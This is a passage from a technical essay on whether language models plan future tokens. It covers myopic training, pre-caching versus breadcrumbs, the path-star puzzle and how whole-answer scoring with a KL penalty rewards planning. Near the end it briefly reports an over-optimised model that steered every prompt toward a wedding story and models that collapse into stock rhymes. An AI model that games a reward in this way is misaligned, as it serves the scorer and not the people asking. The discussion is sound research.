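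Σᵢ ( ∇ᵢ ℓᵢ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ )

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the token that follows position *i*, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient for the weights as the model uses them at position *i*. The term ∇ᵢ ℓᵢ improves the prediction made at position *i*. The terms ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ, for later positions *j* > *i*, make the activations at position *i* more useful to those positions.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways a model could come to hold information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs account, the computation that helps most with the next token also happens to help with later ones, so later positions reuse it.

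The "an accountant" case looks more like breadcrumbs. A model can predict "an" well only if it expects a noun that starts with a vowel, so the loss on "an" alone trains it to represent "accountant" one word early. The same is true whenever a planned word affects the next token. Backward planning, as Hanna and Ameisen define it, can therefore arise from next-token prediction without any gradient from later tokens. It is harder to explain this way why a model would store a rhyme sound at a line break and not use it until the end of the next line, because the stored sound does little to help predict the next token.

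### Blocking the gradient between positions

To measure how much pre-caching helps, Wu and colleagues removed the terms ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ from training. In this "myopic training", the model can still attend to earlier positions, but the loss at a later position never changes what the model learns to compute at an earlier one. They call the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one the myopia gap.

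They first built a task that is very hard without pre-caching. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number *x*ₙ and a switch *z*ₙ, which is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It has to output

*y*ₙ = *z*ₙ [ sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀) ] + (1 − *z*ₙ) *x*ₙ

When the switch is off, the model copies the current number. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the ten numbers before it. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine in the first layer, at the position where the number arrives, and add up ten of them in the second. A sine doesn't help with the prediction at its own position, so a myopic model gains nothing by computing it there and would have to compute all ten at once in its last layer.

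| Probability that the switch is on | Loss, myopic training | Loss, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models learned almost nothing about the sines. In the ordinary models, probes detected the sine of the current number after the first layer, as the pre-caching hypothesis predicts.

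The row for 0.01 matters most for planning. With the switch on only 1% of the time, about 90% of the sines never contribute to any output, yet the model learned to compute them. So training can teach a model to prepare for something that usually doesn't happen, at least when preparation uses few resources and the model can't easily do the work later.

Multiplication gives a less artificial example. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. They also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. This helped the ordinary model, which seems to have used the positions of the zeros for calculation, but reduced the myopic model's accuracy on two five-digit numbers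 from 39% to 5%.

### The gap on ordinary text

The gap was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, a gap of 0.12. A model with no access to earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Using earlier text therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved about 94% of that reduction without any pre-caching.

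The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token. It did worse later on, when the ordinary model could use more information prepared at earlier tokens.

Preparing for later tokens also made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. To measure this, the researchers trained another model that took its information about earlier positions from the finished ordinary model, so it didn't need to prepare anything for later positions. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 mostly computes what it needs for the next token, and later positions benefit as a side effect.

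Wu and colleagues then tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. This fits other experiments in which planning grew with scale, but the result is harder to interpret than the one for GPT-2. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken too much data, so they started from finished Pythia models and trained them further, with or without the gradient from later tokens. The measured gap could be too small if the myopic models kept some of the pre-caching they began with, or too large if those models needed more training to adjust to losing it.

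The next token influences training more than later tokens do. At checkpoints throughout the training of Pythia 410M, the part of the gradient from the next token was consistently larger than the part from all later tokens.

None of these language experiments could detect preparation for anything more than 64 tokens ahead, because no passage was longer than that. The gap also covers every kind of preparation, including pre-caching that involves no plan for a particular word. For example, a model may work out who "she" refers to and store the answer for later.

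### What preparation costs

Predicting the next token and preparing for later ones may compete if a position has to use the same activations for both. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this by giving the model an extra step after every token. The ordinary step stores information for later positions, and the extra step predicts the next token. Later positions can read the extra steps only within a window of 64 tokens, so any information the model needs beyond that window has to come from the ordinary steps.

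This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. The larger gain seems to come from the extra computation rather than from worse competition between the two jobs in larger models. The researchers also tried a version with the extra step in which both jobs still shared the same activations, and it improved on the standard model by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. The difference between the two versions, which is the benefit of separating the jobs, was about 0.02 at all five sizes.

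This is close to the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, although they measured it differently. Both results suggest that ordinary models give up a little accuracy on the next token to help later positions. The drop in accuracy is probably too small to stop models from planning. But the benefit may be small too, and a model will learn to plan only if the benefit outweighs the drop.

### A third route through shared weights

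A model uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps predict the next token at some positions, training will produce weights that compute it, and those weights may also compute it at positions where it doesn't help predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. In a couplet, for instance, the weights that find the rhyme at the end of the second line might also compute it at the line break before that line.

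Rofin and colleagues divide the gradient into three parts for any chosen position and layer:

- the direct part comes from the next token's loss and passes through the activations there;
- the pre-cached part comes from later losses and passes through the same activations;
- the shared part doesn't pass through those activations at all, but still changes the weights that compute them.

Myopic training could block pre-caching. To block sharing, the experiments used one set of weights before a certain position and a different set after it.

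In one small task, a two-layer model read ten random tokens and then had to output the token that had most often followed "A". The model has to track which tokens come just after an "A" while reading the random tokens, though this doesn't help it predict the next random token. Models with pre-caching got the first output token right at least 99% of the time, with or without sharing, compared with 76% for models without pre-caching. In a simpler task, where the model only had to output the most common token, accuracy stayed at 96% even with both routes blocked. Pre-caching matters most when one layer has to compute something for the next layer to use at a later position.

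The researchers also studied a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Legal moves depend on only some of the squares on the current board, but probes could also recover the others, though less well. To find out why, the researchers repeated the training exactly and measured how much each part of the gradient helped build the model's representations of the squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these contributions, with higher numbers meaning a larger contribution.

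| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

As expected, the direct part made no clear contribution to the squares that didn't matter for the next move. Pre-caching helped with those squares, but sharing probably helped more. The researchers did only one training run and measured only the 16 central squares. The result still shows that information about the future can appear in a model without any pressure to prepare it at that position.

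For language, Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap in GPT-2, which is surprising because Wu and colleagues found the smallest gaps in small models.

The difference may come from where the two groups blocked the gradient. Attention uses two sets of weights, called keys and values, to read earlier positions. Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient before these weights, so the model could still learn how to read earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after these weights, which would also make it harder for the model to learn to read earlier text. Part of their gap may therefore come from this added difficulty rather than from preparing for later tokens.

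Their other result on the stories doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Probes for grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun, worked about as well in the myopic models as in the ordinary ones. But in the middle layers, the feature that recorded how far through the original story a passage came relied more on pre-caching than on the direct part of the gradient. So a model seems to learn simple grammar without preparing for later tokens, while its ability to track its place in a story depends more on that preparation.

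### Looking for prepared features in Gemma

Retraining a large model in this way would take too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues used a shortcut for Gemma 2 2B. They took about 14,600 sparse autoencoder features from one layer, set each to zero at a token where it was highly active, and measured how much this changed the model's predictions. They then divided the change at later tokens by the change at the next token. A high ratio suggests that the model computes the feature mainly for later use.

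The features with the highest and lowest ratios were mostly about code or the formal structure of text. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had the highest ratio, over 13,000, and a feature for the article "An" had one of the lowest, 0.011. This fits the idea that preparing ahead is more useful in code, because an early line can determine what must come much later.

Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The map tended to rely on features with low ratios, but it should have relied on features with high ratios if models represent later tokens mainly through pre-caching. They call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs account and conclude that the ability to predict later tokens doesn't come from implicit planning.

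The evidence supports breadcrumbs, but the conclusion about planning is too strong. A feature for "accountant" that makes the model write "an" changes the next token, so it may well have a low ratio. It would then count as direct in this analysis, even though it is backward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition. The map also finds whatever helps predict later tokens in general text, where most of its success may come from familiar phrases. It provides little evidence about a feature like "rabbit" at a line break, which may be rare but important when it appears.

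### Why prediction gives only a weak reason to plan

Much of the text that models learn from was written by people who had something in mind before they wrote it. A model that could work out what that was would predict their next words better. In that sense, training a model to predict text rewards it for representing the writer's plan.

But the writer's plan isn't in the text, and the text so far usually fits several plans. Suppose a first line allows ten equally likely rhymes, and each would lead to a different next word. A model that gives each of these words a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30. A model that gives one word 91% and the others 1% each has an average loss of 4.15, because the word it favours is wrong nine times in ten. Training on prediction therefore favours considering several possible endings, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit", over committing to one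 too early.

Planning also helps with only a small share of tokens. If a model gives "an" a probability of 20% without a plan and 90% with one, planning lowers the loss on that token by 1.5. If such a case comes up once every thousand tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.0015. A small model with limited capacity can probably lower its loss more by learning something else. This may be why the smallest Qwen-3 models always write "a", which is right most of the time.

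Teacher forcing further weakens the incentive to plan. A model that predicted "a" before "accountant" has a loss of 1.61 on "an", but the mistake adds no further loss, because the training text then supplies "an" and "financial records" still makes "accountant" easy to predict. A model writing by itself would have to continue from "a", either by finding another noun or by writing "a accountant", and the training loss doesn't measure this.

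### The path-star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing can weaken the incentive to plan, and can even stop a model from learning a task that requires planning, no matter how much data it is trained on.

They separate this from the more familiar criticism that errors build up as a model writes. If a model has a 1% chance of an error at each token, it has about an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens. But this criticism assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well, and perhaps another program could check its output and correct the mistakes. The usual defence of next-token prediction makes a similar assumption. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a perfect next-token predictor could reproduce any kind of text, including text that needed planning.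 This is true, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a predictor.

Their example is a puzzle on a star-shaped graph. Several arms lead out from a central start node, and each arm is a chain of numbered nodes. The model receives the start node, a goal node at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of all the connections. It has to write the path from the start to the goal.

Only the first step is hard, because the model has to choose the right arm. The simplest way to find it is to trace the connections back from the goal to the start, then write the path from start to goal. This requires the model to work out the later nodes before it writes the first.

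During training, though, the model doesn't need to do this for most of the path. When it predicts the third node, the correct second node is already in its input, and only one connection leads onwards from there, so it only has to look up that connection in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintentional cues.

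Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later nodes provide no further training signal. Only the loss on the first node still requires the model to trace the path back from the goal, and that isn't enough for it to learn how. If the model gets any step of the tracing wrong, it ends up at an unrelated node, so a partly correct method does no better than a guess. Training improves a model gradually, so it has no partial successes to build on here. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, for example, only one of 100,000 combinations would work.

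Bachmann and Nagarajan found evidence of this when they trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

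The puzzle isn't too difficult. Even models trained from scratch learned it when the researchers had them write the path backwards from the goal. In this order, each node follows from the one before, so no planning is necessary.

### From the graph to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A novelist may invent a character's secret past to resolve a conflict, but introduce the conflict first. A model that reads the novel in order can learn to predict the resolution from the conflict and the past, without learning that the writer chose them to fit together. They conjecture that such a model would write stories with arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings.

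The graph is an extreme case because its node numbers are random, so nothing indicates the right arm unless the model traces the whole path. But ordinary text is full of partial hints. Even a model that has learned little else can associate "financial records" with "accountant", and this alone improves its prediction of "an". A model can therefore learn some planning gradually from text, starting with the cases where the later word is most obvious.

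Next-token prediction doesn't always fail on the graph puzzle, either. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, trained Llama 3.2 models on it. With ordinary next-token prediction, the 1-billion-parameter model found the right path 50% of the time with two arms, 20% with five and 5% with twenty, the same rates as guessing. The 3-billion-parameter model solved the puzzles with two and five short arms perfectly, but did no better than guessing with twenty short arms or two longer ones. A larger model seems able to learn some of these plans even under teacher forcing, though it still fails on larger graphs.

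### Changing what the model has to predict

If the shortcut is the problem, training should improve when the model can't use it. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by replacing the correct path in the model's input with meaningless placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. This is a form of multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several upcoming tokens at once.

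The method worked on some of the easier graphs. On one with five arms, the pre-trained GPT-2 model learned the nodes nearest the goal first and then worked back to the start, although the training didn't specify that order. This supports their explanation, because the model could learn the first node once the shortcut was gone. On most graphs, however, the models couldn't even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also calls the method inconsistent, but still counts it as further evidence that teacher forcing is at fault.

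Thankaraj and colleagues kept ordinary next-token prediction and changed the training text. In half of the examples, they copied a later part of the text to an earlier point, between special markers. In the graph puzzle, they inserted some of the later nodes just before the first step. The model had to predict these nodes before it could see the correct first node, so it couldn't use the shortcut.

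The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model when the researchers chose the inserted part at random. In the column headed "writes a goal first", the researchers added the opening marker, and the model filled in a later part of the answer before continuing. The last two rows come from a different task, in which the model carried out an algorithm that finds connected groups in a network.

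| Task | Ordinary training | Inserted text, writes normally | Inserted text, writes a goal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, 5 short arms | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Path, 20 short arms | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Path, 2 long arms | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| Algorithm, network of 11 | 62% | 72% | 78% |
| Algorithm, network of 15 | 27% | 48% | 51% |

The middle column concerns hidden planning. The model writes its answer in the usual way, with no goal in the text, so if it chooses the right arm, it must have worked out something about the path internally. It chose the right arm every time on the short graphs. On the long ones, it needed to write the goal down first, which makes the plan explicit. The 3-billion-parameter model could solve the long graphs without writing a goal.

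The method helped less with ordinary writing. Thankaraj and colleagues trained models on TinyStories and used GPT-4 to compare their stories. When they gave the new model a sentence to work towards, GPT-4 chose its stories over those of an ordinary model with only examples in its prompt 77% of the time. The new model can evidently steer a story towards a goal it is given. But when both models simply continued a story, GPT-4 chose the new model's version only 40% of the time, with a confidence interval of 36% to 45%. The reasons GPT-4 gave mostly concerned the endings, where better planning should have helped.

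## Why a score on the whole answer makes planning worth more

When a model learns from existing text, its predictions can't change what comes next. It does best by giving each possible next token its actual probability of occurring. But if the model is trained on scores for whole answers, each token it picks affects the rest of the answer and therefore the score. The best choice then depends on where each token leads, which makes planning more useful.

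An early form of this argument appears in the comments on *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture about models that give nearly the same answer every time. One commenter suspected that ChatGPT planned its rhymes more than base models did, because its rhymes fitted too well to have been found only at the last word. Another replied that tuning might leave the amount of looking ahead the same and change only how the model uses it. Suppose a base model always identifies a few coherent ways for the text to continue. It should make the first word of each only slightly more likely, because text usually continues in some other way. After tuning, it should make those words much more likely, because the coherent continuations reliably score well.

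That reply explains why a model might rely more on foresight it already has. To conclude that training also improves the foresight, we have to add that a model gains more from getting better at foresight when foresight becomes more useful.

### What foresight is worth

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose five words could begin the next sentence, and a model without foresight gives each a 20% probability. One of the five, A, begins a continuation that a model with foresight can foresee. Which word is A depends on the prompt, so the model without foresight can't learn to favour one word every time.

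Let *q* be the share of text that follows the foreseen path, and let the rest begin with any of the five words at random. The true probability of A is then *p* = *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*). On average, knowing which word is A lowers the loss on the first word by

*p* ln(*p* / 0.2) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / 0.8)

The result is in nats, the unit for losses that use the natural logarithm. If 5% of text follows the foreseen path, the true probability of A is 0.24 and foresight reduces the loss by about 0.005 nats. If 90% of text follows it, the probability is 0.92 and foresight reduces the loss by about 1.22 nats, roughly 250 times as much.

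Scoring whole answers could move a model from the first situation towards the second. Suppose answers on the foreseen path pass a test 90% of the time and other answers pass 10% of the time. The model writes many answers, training fits it to the ones that pass, and the process repeats. Each round multiplies the odds that an answer follows the foreseen path by nine.

| Training text | On the foreseen path | Probability of A | Nats saved by foresight |
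|---|---|---|---|
| Existing text | 5% | 0.24 | 0.005 |
| Passing answers, round 1 | 32% | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Passing answers, round 2 | 81% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Passing answers, round 3 | 97% | 0.98 | 1.48 |

This is simpler than real training, but it resembles policy gradient methods, a common way to train on whole-answer scores. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) study path-finding problems in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They prove that if a correct answer to these problems scores 1, any other answer scores 0, and there is no further penalty, the loss is the same as in ordinary training on the correct answers alone.

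The example assumes that the model has some foresight to begin with. If it can't tell which word is A, it will learn from the passing answers that all five words are equally common, and its next answers will start no better than before. The example also assumes that coherence affects the score a good deal. If answers on the foreseen path passed 50% of the time and others 40%, it would take more than twenty rounds to get from 5% to 90%.

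The calculation also applies to text that nobody has scored. If people wrote example answers that followed a foreseeable path 90% of the time, a model trained to predict them would save the same 1.22 nats. Conjecture originally attributed the repetitive answers of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, to training on human ratings, but according to a later correction to its post, OpenAI probably didn't train the model that way. So a model can become more predictable without learning from scores on its own answers. The advantage of scores is that nobody has to write the coherent text in advance, because the model can find it by trying different answers.

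### The best policy under a score

Developers usually don't maximise the score alone, because a model can learn to write odd text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, over the answers the new model writes. If *r* is the score and *b* is the weight of the penalty, the aim is to maximise

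average of *r* − *b* × KL(new model, starting model)

Let π₀(*y*) be the starting model's probability of writing an answer *y*. The best possible model then gives that answer the probability

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the aim. For any new model π, the average score minus the penalty equals

*b* ln *Z* − *b* × KL(π, π\*)

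A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are the same, so the best choice is π = π\*.

A model writes one token at a time, so the useful question is what this means for a single token. Take the text so far, *s*, and a possible next token, *t*. Adding up the probabilities of all the answers that begin with *s* followed by *t*, and dividing by the total for all the answers that begin with *s*, gives

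π\*(*t* | *s*) = π₀(*t* | *s*) × *V*(*s*, *t*) / *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*, *t*) is the average of exp(*r*/*b*) over all the ways the starting model might finish the answer after writing *t*, and *V*(*s*) is the same average before it picks *t*. The best model therefore multiplies the starting model's probability for each token by an estimate of how well the answer will turn out after that token, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

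To come close to the best policy, a model has to learn to estimate *V* from the text so far, because it has only one pass per token when it is writing normally. A separate program could instead estimate *V* by having the starting model finish the answer hundreds of times after each candidate token and scoring the results.

### A line with two choices

Suppose a line of verse involves just two choices, an opening and an ending. The starting model uses opening A 20% of the time and opening B 80% of the time. Its ending rhymes after 60% of the A openings but only 10% of the B openings, so 20% of its lines rhyme overall. A rhyming line scores 1, any other line scores 0, and *b* is 0.25.

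Since exp(1/0.25) is about 54.6, the two multipliers are:

- for A, 0.6 × 54.6 + 0.4 = 33.2
- for B, 0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9 = 6.4

Multiplying these by 0.2 and 0.8 and rescaling gives A a probability of 0.57, nearly three times the original 0.2. The best model therefore opens with A more often, even though opening with A doesn't raise the score by itself.

The weight of the penalty, *b*, limits the change. With *b* at 1, the probability of A rises only to 0.30. As *b* approaches zero, the probability approaches 0.60, because 60% of the starting model's rhyming lines begin with A. In that limit, the best model writes just as the starting model would if we discarded every line that didn't rhyme.

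Besides changing the opening, the model can get better at finding a rhyme once it reaches the end. The table shows these two changes separately, using the best model's probabilities for each.

| What changes from the starting model | Lines that rhyme | Average score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0.20 |
| Only the opening | 38% | 0.30 |
| Only the ending | 88% | 0.55 |
| Both | 93% | 0.62 |

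In this example, a model that ignores the rhyme until the last word and then searches thoroughly for one gets more than four-fifths of the possible improvement. So a whole-answer score rewards better improvisation much more than it rewards planning.

The result changes if a poor opening is hard to finish with a rhyme. Suppose opening B leaves almost no sensible word that rhymes, so the starting model finds one only 0.1% of the time. Changing only the ending produces a rhyme in 24% of lines, while changing both the opening and the ending produces one in 88%. The best model uses opening A 89% of the time.

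The argument for planning is therefore strongest when the model can't repair a poor start later. Code has clear cases, such as the sort call that Gemma-2-2B closed too early. The function returns the wrong order on that line, so nothing the model writes afterward can fix it. A poor start is easier to repair in many lines of verse, especially if the scorer gives little weight to whether the rhyme makes sense.

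### From a forecast to a plan

The quantity *V* is a forecast of the score, and a model could estimate it without representing any particular later word. If opening A were better for every prompt, the model could learn to use A more often without looking ahead. If the better opening depends on the prompt, the model has to use information from the prompt, but a rough cue may be enough. For example, it could learn that short, plain openings score well after first lines that end in common sounds.

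A forecast that an opening will probably lead to a good line doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, because the forecast doesn't specify the word at the end of the line.

For a rhyme, representing possible last words seems a natural way to make the forecast. To judge whether "His hunger was like a starving" is a promising start after "grab it", it helps to have thought of "rabbit". A model that already has features for words and sounds could reuse them here, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do. Training on scores could therefore plausibly lead a model to plan for a particular word, though it doesn't have to.

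### Why a planner has to be predictable

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, give another reason to expect more planning after training on scores. They distinguish a world model, which predicts what might come next in any document, from an agent model, which acts towards a goal. A world model has to preserve the real uncertainty in human writing, whereas an agent model has to make its future actions largely predictable to itself in advance if it is to produce a long, coherent answer. They argue that the conflict between predicting and acting may therefore be fundamental, and suggest that a system good at both might need to combine two models.

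In the couplet, writing "like a starving" to prepare for "rabbit" helps only if the model then writes "rabbit" or something similar. If it were equally likely to write "habit", the preparation would do harm half the time. Preparing is therefore more useful when the model predictably follows through, and it also makes following through more useful.

A transformer's activations at the line break after the first line depend only on the text so far. Chance enters when the program picks a token, so the same first line always produces the same activations at the line break. A hidden plan that forms there therefore can't be "rabbit" on one attempt and "habit" on the next.

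A base model is trained to match what poets write, so its lines should end in as wide a range of rhymes as theirs do. It can represent several candidate rhymes at the line break, but it has to leave the choice among them to the words it samples afterwards. A model that learns from scores doesn't have to match poets. If committing to one rhyme at the line break leads to a better line, it can do so every time it gets that prompt.

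The KL penalty, however, discourages the model from settling on one ending. Always choosing the same one of ten equally likely endings adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the KL divergence. With *b* at 0.25, the resulting penalty is 0.58, on a scale where the best line scores 1. If all ten endings lead to equally good lines, the best model keeps using all ten. It should commit to one only when doing so improves the line enough to outweigh the penalty.

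Li and colleagues argue that a successful planner must be able to predict its own text, but a model may be able to do this without planning. For example, a model that gives one stock reply to every question can predict its own text perfectly.

### Writing on from a mistake

Hanna and Ameisen's conjecture about teacher forcing gives another reason to plan in on-policy training, where the true text no longer corrects the model's mistakes.

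Suppose a model describes someone who handles financial records and writes "an" 20% of the time, always followed by "accountant". The other 80% of the time it writes "a", followed half the time by "bookkeeper" and half the time by "accountant", which is ungrammatical after "a". If grammatical answers score 1 and ungrammatical ones score 0, the model's average score is 0.60. Answers that begin with "an" average 1, while those that begin with "a" average 0.50, so training on this score tends to make "an" more likely.

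But the model can also raise its average score to 1 by always writing "bookkeeper" after "a". This requires no planning, because the model picks a noun to suit the article already there. On-policy training exposes the model to the consequences of its own poor planning, but it also teaches the model to recover from them. As with the two-choice line, planning has a clear advantage only when recovery is difficult.

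On-policy training can also make a rare decision matter more. Predicting "an" correctly barely lowers the average loss in first-stage training, but if any answer with the wrong article fails a test, that one token can determine the score. The effect depends on how answers are scored. Human raters may forgive a wrong article in a helpful answer, but a program with a misplaced bracket usually fails its tests.

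### Credit for an early word

It is hard to tell from a single score at the end which earlier words deserve credit, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. The simplest policy gradient method applies the whole answer's score to every token. If a line is rewarded for rhyming, training makes all of its words more likely, including those that had nothing to do with the rhyme. A pass-or-fail score also carries at most one bit of information about an answer that may be hundreds of tokens long, while first-stage training provides a separate target for each token.

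The method still gives the right credit on average, but it takes many attempts. Over those attempts, a word that leads to good answers more often than its alternatives gains probability, while the effects of irrelevant words tend to cancel out.

In the two-choice line, opening A leads to a rhyme 60% of the time and opening B 10%. About six lines with each opening are enough for the expected difference to exceed twice its standard error. If a choice early in a long answer raised the chance of success from 50% to 51%, meeting the same standard would take about 20,000 answers with each option.

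Training can combine the results of this comparison across many words and prompts. If the same features help the model prepare rhymes in thousands of poems, the small amounts of credit from each poem add up. This suggests that whole-answer scores should strengthen general habits of preparation more easily than an unusual plan that helps with one kind of answer. They should also strengthen short plans more easily than long ones, because other choices are less likely to obscure the early word's effect.

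Developers can reduce the problem by scoring individual steps. Wang and colleagues analyse this for Q-learning, a method common in game playing but rare in language models. Q-learning trains the model's raw score for each possible next token to equal the reward that will eventually follow, which is close to training the model to estimate *V* directly.

When the only reward came at the end of a correct path, Q-learning learned biased estimates of the value of each step. The bias disappeared when the model received a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each move between two unconnected points. A final score therefore doesn't automatically teach a model the value of each step. This result is specific to Q-learning, and the same study finds that policy gradient can learn correct paths from a final score alone.

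### Scoring well without a plan

A model may also find an answer that scores well and needs no planning. The commenter who suspected ChatGPT of planning its rhymes also noticed that it wrote almost all its poems in rhyming four-line stanzas, even when users asked for something else. He thought it was reusing memorised rhymes. A model that always rhymes "day" with "way" can rhyme reliably without finding a new ending for each poem. If such a poem scores 0.85 and a planned one scores 0.90, planning adds only 0.05 to the score.

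Another comment in the same discussion describes a more extreme case, in which OpenAI had trained a model too strongly to write text that a reward model would rate as positive. The model's text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. It usually reached the wedding through a sensible transition, but at least once it ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

Those transitions may not show backward planning, even though the earlier sentences lead up to the wedding. The model might have got there by choosing slightly more cheerful words at each step. The ending was also the same for every prompt, so the model didn't need to work out a new goal.

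The KL penalty discourages stock answers, but only if it is large enough. Suppose a stock answer scores 0.05 more than another answer that was equally likely at the start. With *b* at 0.25, the best model writes the stock answer 1.2 times as often as the other. With *b* at 0.01, the ratio is nearly 150. A small difference in score can then make the model write almost nothing but the higher-scoring answer, whether or not that answer required planning.

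Stock answers score lower when the scorer checks whether an answer suits its particular prompt. A poem about a carrot that rhymes "day" with "way" might lose points because its ending has nothing to do with carrots. To score well, the model would need an ending that fits both the subject and the rhyme, and choosing "rabbit" early is most useful when the ending has to fit both.

### Whether training finds the better policy

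The formula for the best policy describes what the score favours, but training may not reach that policy. The network may lack the capacity to estimate *V*, or training may produce a simpler strategy that scores well enough.

Wang and colleagues studied a case small enough to analyse mathematically. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points, where each possible connection had a 15% chance of existing. The prompt named a starting point and a target, and the model wrote the points in between. They made about a fifth of the possible pairs available for training and reserved the rest for testing.

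The model first learned from ten random paths for each training pair. Under the researchers' assumptions, the best solution at this stage is to give each possible next point the same probability it had in the data for that target and current point. If a target and current point never occurred together in the data, every prediction is equally good. This training therefore doesn't push the model to combine the connections it has learned, for example by inferring that C can be reached from A because B can be reached from A and C from B.

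The researchers then had the model write its own paths and scored each finished path as right or wrong. They prove that, without a KL penalty, training keeps lowering the raw scores the model gives to next points that can't lead to the target. On the training pairs, the probability of a wrong path goes to zero. At least in this setting, a single score at the end teaches the model to choose early steps according to where they lead.

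They attribute the improvement over ordinary training mainly to exploration, in which the model finds correct paths that weren't in the original data and then learns from them. They also tested a network based on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle. Each point in the network is an arrangement of coloured blocks, and each connection is a legal move. After ordinary training, the model had learned some of the rarer moves poorly. With both policy gradient and Q-learning, it learned the legal moves better.

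The variety of the model's paths fell throughout training with policy gradient, even after the model had got every training pair right. The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this loss. Adding a KL penalty preserved more variety but reduced accuracy. Q-learning with rewards for individual steps could preserve variety without reducing accuracy.

These results give limited support to the claim about hidden planning. The proofs assume that the model chooses each point using only the target and the current point. The network of connections never changes, so the model can store in its weights which next step leads towards which target. The target is always in its prompt, so unlike Haiku with "rabbit", the model never has to think of one and remember it. It learns to choose steps that lead to the target, but it could do this by looking up each step only when it needs to take it.

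The link between policy gradient and ordinary training also points to a case where scores should help very little. In the star-shaped puzzle of Bachmann and Nagarajan, the connections change with every prompt and each prompt has exactly one correct path. If a correct path scores 1 and any other path scores 0, the model's average score on a prompt is just *p*, its probability of writing the correct path. The gradient of the average score is

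∇*p* = *p* × ∇ln *p*

Ordinary training on the correct path follows ∇ln *p*. Training on scores therefore pushes the model in the same direction on average, but more weakly. With twenty arms, a model that guesses the first step has a *p* of about 0.05, so the push is only a twentieth as strong. If training on correct answers couldn't teach the model to trace the path, training on scores for its own guesses probably won't either.

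Training on scores helps more when many different answers are acceptable and the existing text contains few of the best ones. A couplet may have dozens of good second lines, and a program may have many correct versions. When the model writes its own answers, it can produce good combinations of beginning and ending that were not in its training text. Training on the score can then make the model more likely to write a beginning because of the ending it led to.

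## Do post-trained models plan more than their base models?

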